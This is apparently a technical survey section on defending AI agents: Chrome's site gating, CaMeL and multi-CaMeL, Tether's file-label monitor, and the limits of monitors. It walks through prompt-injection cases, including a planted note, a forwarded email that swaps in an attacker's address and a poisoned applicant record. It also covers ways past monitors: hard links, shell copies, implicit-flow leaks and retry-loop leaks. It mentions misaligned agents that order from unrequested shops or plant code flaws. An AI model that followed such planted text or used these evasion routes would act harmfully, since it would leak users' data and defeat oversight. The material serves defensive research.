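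Even so, a narrow grant that is sometimes wrong can be much better than a broad one that never changes. Suppose the user is signed in to 40 sites and a fixed grant covers them all. An instruction to open her webmail would always pass the site check. With a gate as accurate as SkillScope, it would pass about 7% of the time on the first attempt, and the agent would also be unable to reach most of the other sites. The gate is better as long as people don't respond to its mistakes by approving everything.

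The advantage is smaller against a misaligned agent than a hijacked one. A hijacked agent often tries to reach a site unrelated to the task, which the gating function has a fair chance of noticing. A misaligned agent that is only trying to finish the task may visit a relevant site for a bad reason. If the usual grocer has no ricotta, it might order from another shop where the user has a saved card, and the gating function could reasonably approve that shop.

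Planted text can also make a harmful site look relevant. *The Agent Clicks Approve* gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of a billing report. A note planted in the report says that an access review is holding up the work and that the agent should choose the positive option. A link leads to the review on another origin, where clicking that option gives an outside service access the user never mentioned. A gate that approves the link because it concerns billing would let the agent reach the button, and only the critic or a request for confirmation could then stop the click.

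Early judgements are less reliable in long tasks. Daniel Alabi, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made this criticism of OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports his view that each new capability an agent gains should prompt a fresh assessment of its tools and of whether the task should continue. Chrome checks new sites as they come up, which is better than deciding once at the start. But a site that was safe for the agent to type into when it had read only a recipe may be dangerous once it has read a bank statement.

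A fixed outer limit would contain some of these mistakes. Trident keeps each task's permissions inside a larger policy that no model can widen. Chrome also lets companies set fixed limits, through the lists of allowed and blocked sites described in Google's *Gemini in Chrome*. But in the Chromium code, a site on the administrator's allowed list skips the later navigation checks, including the relevance check. If a company blocked everything except five billing sites, its agent could not open a sixth, but it could open all five during any task.

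## CaMeL and Tether: checking tool calls and the data in them

Chrome's origin sets limit where an agent may type but not what it types there, so a planted comment could still make the agent post a user's home address in a public review on her grocer's site. To prevent this, a monitor has to identify what the agent is trying to do and where the text came from. A tool call such as `post_review(shop, text)` names the action and its arguments, whereas the kernel handles only encrypted traffic to the shop. To track where the text came from, CaMeL and Tether attach labels to data and check them before the agent acts.

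### A program written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, follows Willison's proposal to divide an agent between two language models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and stores what they return.

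The interpreter gives every value two labels, one for its sources and one for its readers, the people who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the tool, the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

For example, Ana asks her agent to send the budget to the address in Bob's latest email. The privileged model might write:

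```
mail = latest_email("Bob")
address = ask_quarantined("Which address does he give?", mail)
budget = get_file("budget")
send_email(address, budget)
```

When the program reaches its last line, the interpreter holds three values.

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| mail | Bob's email | Ana, Bob |
| address | Bob's email, through the quarantined model | Ana, Bob |
| budget | Ana's files | Ana, Bob, Carla |

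Suppose the policy for email is

send_email(r, d) is allowed exactly when r ∈ readers(d)

and an attacker has planted text in a message that Bob forwarded. If the text tells the agent to delete Ana's calendar, nothing happens, because the privileged model never reads it and the program has no line that deletes anything. If the text gives Eve's address as Bob's, the quarantined model may well believe it, and the program will try to send Eve the budget. The policy refuses because Eve is not one of the budget's readers. With Bob's real address, the same line of the program goes ahead. A network check would treat the two emails alike, since both go to Ana's mail server.

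A policy can also check sources, for example with a stricter rule that the recipient's address must come from the user. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the agent finds Bob's address in a Slack channel and tries to send him "Meeting at 3pm". The rule blocks this message even if nobody has planted anything in the channel.

The fixed program protects the user only if the quarantined model controls none of the program's steps, a condition that *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states explicitly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a case that broke this condition. A test user asked the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a loop that could run whichever tool the file named. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies switched off.

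### What CaMeL costs on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, along with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. It also reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the rival design completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

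Nikolaou and colleagues ran the harmless tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and compared CaMeL with CaMeLoT, their extension of it. Their results help explain the losses.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| CaMeL completed the task | 49 |
| The program ran but did not do what the user wanted | 22 |
| Both systems' policies refused | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT completed the task, mostly because a CaMeL policy refused | 9 |

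CaMeL therefore fails tasks for two reasons. In the second row, the privileged model wrote a poor program, and in the last two rows, the policies mostly refused an acceptable one. Garby and colleagues isolated the second effect on the banking tasks. With policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each of two models, about half as many as with policies off. With policies on, every attack they ran to completion failed.

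Better models reduce the first loss. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, with no policies. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so the developers also had to describe the exact format of every tool's output.

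A better model helps less with the second loss. It may find a program that the policies accept, but no such program exists if the task itself requires a data flow they forbid.

The benefit of CaMeL is also smaller for newer models, at least on this kind of test. Without CaMeL, attacks in an extended version of AgentDojo succeeded in 36.1% of runs against GPT-4.1 and in none of 949 runs against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the GPT-5.5 result, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and testers who adapt their attacks have succeeded against every leading model they tried. CaMeL is still attractive because its protection does not depend on a model recognising the attack.

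Much of that protection comes from the fixed program alone. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack in the banking tests, the attack needs a step that the user's task would never involve, such as a payment during a request to summarise recent spending. Labels and policies matter for the other 47.

### When one agent instructs another

Developers increasingly have a central agent hand parts of a task to specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent its own CaMeL does not protect the whole system. In their test, a user asks the system to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack.

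1. A database agent fetches the applicants' records. One contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.
2. The central agent has its quarantined model summarise the records. So far, no privileged model has read them.
3. The central agent puts the summary, with the planted instruction, in a message to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treats that message as its user's request. Its privileged model reads the instruction and writes a program that sends both the Slack message and the email.

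The data loses its label in step 3 because the notification agent treats whatever its caller writes as trusted. This is close to Hardy's confused deputy, since the notification agent uses its own access to email on behalf of someone who edited a database record.

The team's fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's output. Such text must be sent as a variable, which keeps its labels and which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

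The 0.2% figure shows that the gap rarely mattered for AgentDojo's standard attacks. But an attacker who knew how the agents were connected could target it, as in the job applicant test.

### Labels that follow files

CaMeL works because the interpreter knows what each tool does. A coding agent's main tool is a shell, and a command such as `python report.py` could do almost anything. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor for agents of this kind. Tether finds out what a command does by running it where the effects are still reversible:

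1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, so that changes to files remain provisional.
2. It records the command's system calls, while a local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. It translates these records into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`.
4. A policy engine checks the actions. If it allows all of them so far, Tether forwards the request or keeps the changed files. Otherwise, it discards them.

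In the paper's main example, a company wants to keep its server inventory off GitHub, but its agent may upload status reports there.

| Step | Command | Report's label beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload the report to GitHub | Public | allow |
| 2 | copy the inventory over the report | Public | allow, and the report becomes Sensitive |
| 3 | upload the report to GitHub | Sensitive | deny |

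Steps 1 and 3 are the same command, with the same file name and destination. A monitor that examines each command separately has to treat them alike. Tether can distinguish them because it keeps a record of step 2.

The rule that does this is short:

on uploadNet(src, dest): allow if σ(src) ⊑ Public, otherwise deny

Here σ(src) is the label on the file's contents, and ⊑ means "no more restricted than". The secrecy labels are Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. A second scale, Trusted < Untrusted, records whether an outsider could have influenced the data.

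Between actions, the engine remembers a state with three parts, ⟨T, P, σ⟩. T is the combined label of everything the agent has read, P records whether the agent has administrator rights, and σ gives the label of each file and network destination. Each allowed action updates the state in a fixed way. Reading a file r, for instance, changes T to

T ⊔ σ(r)

where ⊔ takes the more restrictive label on each scale. An agent that starts at (Public, Trusted) and reads the inventory moves to (Sensitive, Trusted). If it then reads a stranger's web page, it moves to (Sensitive, Untrusted).

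None of the eleven actions lowers T. In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, an agent whose T has risen above Internal cannot send anything to outside hosts, so an agent that has read the inventory could not upload even a harmless report for the rest of the session. Not every command counts as reading, which limits the effect. Copying a file, for example, labels the copy without changing T, because the contents never enter the model's context.

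Within a policy, one refusal overrides any number of permissions. A policy can also "require" another policy, whose refusals it cannot override. A company could use this to set limits that a project's own policy cannot relax.

### What is proved and what was tested

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved some facts about every policy, for example that the order of the rules makes no difference and that a refused action leaves the state unchanged. For their own policy of 24 rules, they proved seven guarantees about sequences of actions of any length. Two of these are that Secret data never leaves the local machines and that Sensitive data reaches only those machines and the application's own services, such as its database. A language model may write the proof, since Lean rejects incorrect ones.

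These proofs cover abstract actions but not the software that translates system calls into them. If that software misses a copy, the engine will apply the right rule to the wrong label. The team therefore tested the translation with randomly generated commands and with an AI agent told to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version, partly because Tether overlooked hard links, which give one file a second name. It never succeeded against the third version, although this test had only ten tasks.

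The main evaluation replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. For comparison, the team gave the same runs to Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a language model to approve commands.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
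| Auto mode, given Tether's policy as text | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto mode missed attacks inside scripts, because it judged the command without running it. It also sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

The perfect score covers only the attacks that Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs need a judgement about content, such as whether a change to a program is malicious. Many other runs used databases or left processes running in the background, and Tether can only block those operations or ask the user about them. The team also refined its policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so 4.7% may be optimistic for a project the policy wasn't tuned for.

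Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected system files that the task had not requested, and seven contacted hosts that the task had not declared. A user might well want to know about these 57 runs. Blocking the other 17 was a mistake. A command that searches every file for a word also opens secret files, so Tether has to treat them as read by the agent.

### Typed tools and a general shell

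The same concern, that a sensitive file might leave under another name, is much easier to express as a policy for some tools than for others. A typed tool, such as `CopyFile(source, destination)`, does one thing and takes named arguments. Sistla and colleagues use Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon Web Services whose rules can refer to past events, to compare typed tools with a shell.

With typed tools for copying, writing and uploading, a Dogwood rule can block the upload of any file that the agent copied the inventory into during the past 24 hours and has not rewritten since. This is nearly what the company wants. With a general shell, each past event is only a line of text, so the rule has to specify that line.

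| How the agent copies the inventory | Rule over typed tools | Rule over shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| `CopyFile`, or `cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt` | upload refused | upload refused |
| `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt` | not available without a shell | upload allowed |

There are many ways to copy a file in a shell, so an agent could avoid the rule without trying. A user who approved the shell rule might reasonably believe that it protected the inventory.

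Typed tools have a gap too. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file to the report, the rule no longer matches, and catching it takes a second rule. With m tools that can copy data, covering every chain of up to k copies takes

m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. Three such tools and chains of up to four copies would need 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a fifth copy would escape them all. Tether needs one rule, because each copy inherits the label of the one before.

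A single broader Dogwood rule could block uploads of any file written after the agent read the inventory. This would catch chains of any length, but it would also stop the agent from uploading a report it made from a public template.

This comparison comes from Tether's developers, who could not run Dogwood on their benchmarks. Amazon also offers a shell that records which files its built-in commands read and write, which makes the difference smaller. Even so, developers whose agents need only a few operations would do well to offer those as typed tools and leave out the shell, though this is rarely possible for coding agents.

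### A leak that no single run reveals

Tether's mistakes with searches reflect a general limit on monitors. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can watch a program run and stop it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens" (summarised in Basin et al., 2012). A program breaks such a rule at a definite moment, so the monitor can stop it just before.

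According to the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a monitor can enforce "Don't send msg after reading file F", but it cannot enforce a rule that one value is not correlated with another, or that every request eventually gets an answer.

Information flow belongs to the second kind. A program keeps a secret s from an outsider if what the outsider observes is the same whatever the secret is:

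out(x, s) = out(x, s′) for every s and s′

where x stands for the inputs that are not secret. Checking this takes at least two runs, one for each side of the equation, and a monitor sees only the run in front of it.

Garby and colleagues use a trick from the 1970s to show how this produces a leak in CaMeL. Suppose a program handles a secret bank balance and starts with two public values, `tmp` and `rich`, both set to "yes". An outsider will learn whether the balance exceeds 500.

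| Instruction | Run with a balance of 900 | Run with a balance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is over 500, set `tmp` to "no" | `tmp` is "no" and secret | skipped, so `tmp` stays "yes" and public |
| If `tmp` is "yes", set `rich` to "no" | skipped, so `rich` stays "yes" and public | `rich` is "no" and public |
| If `rich` is "yes", email the outsider | email sent | no email |

In the first run, CaMeL allows the email because the decision to send it depends only on `rich`, which has a public label. CaMeL labels a value when the program changes it, so it misses the secret that the program leaks by skipping an instruction and leaving `rich` unchanged.

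A monitor can close this gap by refusing every email once the program has read the balance, a rule it can enforce by watching a single run. But if a program reads the balance, displays it to the account's owner, and then emails a colleague "Meeting at 3pm", the monitor refuses that email too. The email reveals nothing about the balance, since its words are the same whether the balance is 900 or 100. Any monitor that blocks all such leaks by watching one run will also refuse some harmless actions. Finer labels can reduce the number of these refusals, but not to zero.

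A refusal can reveal information. CaMeL runs its programs inside a loop that tries again after a failure, and it doesn't label that loop. If the policy refuses only when the balance is over some amount, each attempt reveals one bit, and ten attempts are enough to find a balance between 0 and 1,023.

How much these leaks matter depends on the model that writes the program. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes it before reading any untrusted text, so a stranger's email is unlikely to put the three instructions above into it. But a misaligned model could write them without outside influence, and CaMeL assumes that its privileged model acts in the user's interest.

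One way around Schneider's limit is to examine the program instead of a run. CaMeLoT turns the privileged model's program into a diagram of the paths it could take and checks every path before the first tool call. It can therefore enforce rules such as "any incident ticket that the agent opens must later be resolved or escalated". In a test with seven unsafe programs for a security team's agent, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. When a program fails the check, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model the path that broke the rule so that the model can try again.

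CaMeLoT relies on conservative assumptions about facts that emerge only during the run. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce 28 CaMeL policies in it and could express 22. CaMeL still handles the others, such as those that depend on who can currently read a shared file.

Garby and colleagues instead designed a new programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved in Lean that its labels stop leaks like the one in the table. The proof doesn't rule out a program revealing information by failing to finish. On the banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL with its policies off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It avoids CaMeL's large drop in completed tasks partly because its programs may "endorse" untrusted data, deliberately and visibly marking it as trusted. Without endorsement, it completed notably fewer tasks.

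### Why tool checks need the operating system

A policy on `send_email` limits where the agent can send data only if the agent has no other way to send it. If another tool starts a program, that program can open its own connection, and the policy never applies. Zou and colleagues make this criticism of software that checks a tool's arguments from within the agent's process, because a child process inside a tool can do more than the arguments show.

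The operating system can block these other ways for data to leave. Suppose a company's agent has two tools. `send_email` contacts the company's mail server, and `run_tests` runs a project's code, which may contact a package registry. The tool check covers email recipients, and the network check allows connections only to the mail server and the registry.

| Attempt | Tool check only | Network check only | Both |
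|---|---|---|---|
| Use `send_email` to send the salary list to an outsider | deny | allow | deny |
| Use `run_tests` to run code that contacts an attacker's server | allow | deny | deny |
| Use `run_tests` to run code that uploads the salary list to the registry | allow | allow | allow |

Each check covers a case that the other misses. The case in the third row requires either a file rule that stops the tests from reading the salary list, or labels that follow the data inside the command, as in Tether.

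The operating system also protects the monitor itself. Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamperproof, but a check may be open to tampering if it shares a process with the agent's other code. Pirch and colleagues found that four popular agents all enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. An attacker who took over that code could switch off the check. Running the monitor as a separate process, with rights that the agent lacks, prevents the attacker from doing so.

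Tether also relies on the kernel to block shared memory and a fast interface called io_uring, because Linux programs can use either to move data without making the calls that Tether records. Tether can read encrypted web traffic only when it goes to the simulated services in its tests, so for real websites it would need a decrypting proxy like the one in Sandlock.

In return, the tool check supplies context that the operating system's rules lack, such as who may read the budget and whether Eve's address came from Ana or a stranger.

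Tool checks also help with remote tool servers. A monitor on the laptop can allow the call `get_order(4417)` and refuse `run_query(...)`, even though both go to the same address. But the monitor can't check that the server does what the tool's name implies.

### Who writes the policies

How well labels work depends on the person or program that assigns them. Sistla and colleagues note that security specialists took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux. They shortened the process for Tether by having a language model propose rules, testing the rules on recorded runs, checking the guarantees in Lean and repeating these steps. The rules stay the same for every task, but someone still has to list which files are sensitive and which hosts a task may contact.

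A proof does not reveal a missing entry in those lists. The tested policy treats unlabelled files as Public and Trusted, and it allows any action that no rule mentions. If an administrator forgets to label the salary list, the agent can upload it without violating any of the seven guarantees. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about such permissive defaults. A policy written in Tether's language can instead deny by default and give unlabelled files a restrictive label, but this would presumably cause more false alarms.

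CaMeL attaches policies to tools, so a developer can write them once for every user of the tool. It can often get the list of who may read a document from the document's existing sharing settings. This is less work than labelling a whole file system, but it relies on people keeping those settings correct.

### How often people would be asked

Instead of refusing a tool call and ending the task, the monitor could prompt the user for approval. That would allow many of the harmless tasks that CaMeL stops to be completed, but it could also bring back approval fatigue. Based on Nikolaou and colleagues' figures, CaMeL would have interrupted at least 17 of the 97 harmless tasks, or about 18%.

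Even a lower rate produces mostly pointless questions when attacks are rare. Suppose one task in 1,000 is an attack, and Tether catches every attack and 4.7% of harmless tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks it will stop

1 + 0.047 × 999 ≈ 48

and 47 of those will be harmless. A user who always clicked "yes" would be right 98% of the time.

The questions could at least be easier to answer than whether to run a particular shell command. A monitor with labels can show the user a prompt such as "Send the budget to eve@attacker.example, an address that appeared in a forwarded message?" Most people could answer that, unless they had already approved so many similar requests that they no longer read them carefully.

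### Harm that the user's own request permits

In some attacks, the harmful step is one the user asked for. Garby and colleagues describe a banking task in which the user tells the agent to read a bill and pay it, and the attacker replaces the bill with his own. Reading the file and making a payment are both part of the request, and the account number is supposed to come from the file. Both successful attacks on their agent involved this task, as did one of the two that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. The CaMeL paper places this task outside the threats that CaMeL is meant to stop.

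Refusing to pay any account number that comes from a file would block the attack, but it would also block every legitimate bill. A list of known suppliers would work better, because the system could then use a label to decide whether to allow a payment. A person would still need to check the first bill from a new supplier.

Labels are more useful when the harm depends on who receives the data. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the user told the agent to upload cloud credentials, so a rule about sources would have allowed the upload. A rule about who may read the data could still have blocked it, because nobody outside the company is entitled to read those credentials. Tether's tested policy is stricter. It labels a common type of cloud credentials file as Secret and bars the agent from reading Secret data, no matter who asks.

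Neither system can detect harmful work that stays within the agent's permissions. If a user asks an agent to fix a program, a misaligned or hijacked agent may write a flaw into a file it is supposed to edit. Every label is correct and no data goes anywhere it shouldn't. Sistla and colleagues suggest pairing Tether with a language model that reads the change, although that model could also be mistaken or deceived.
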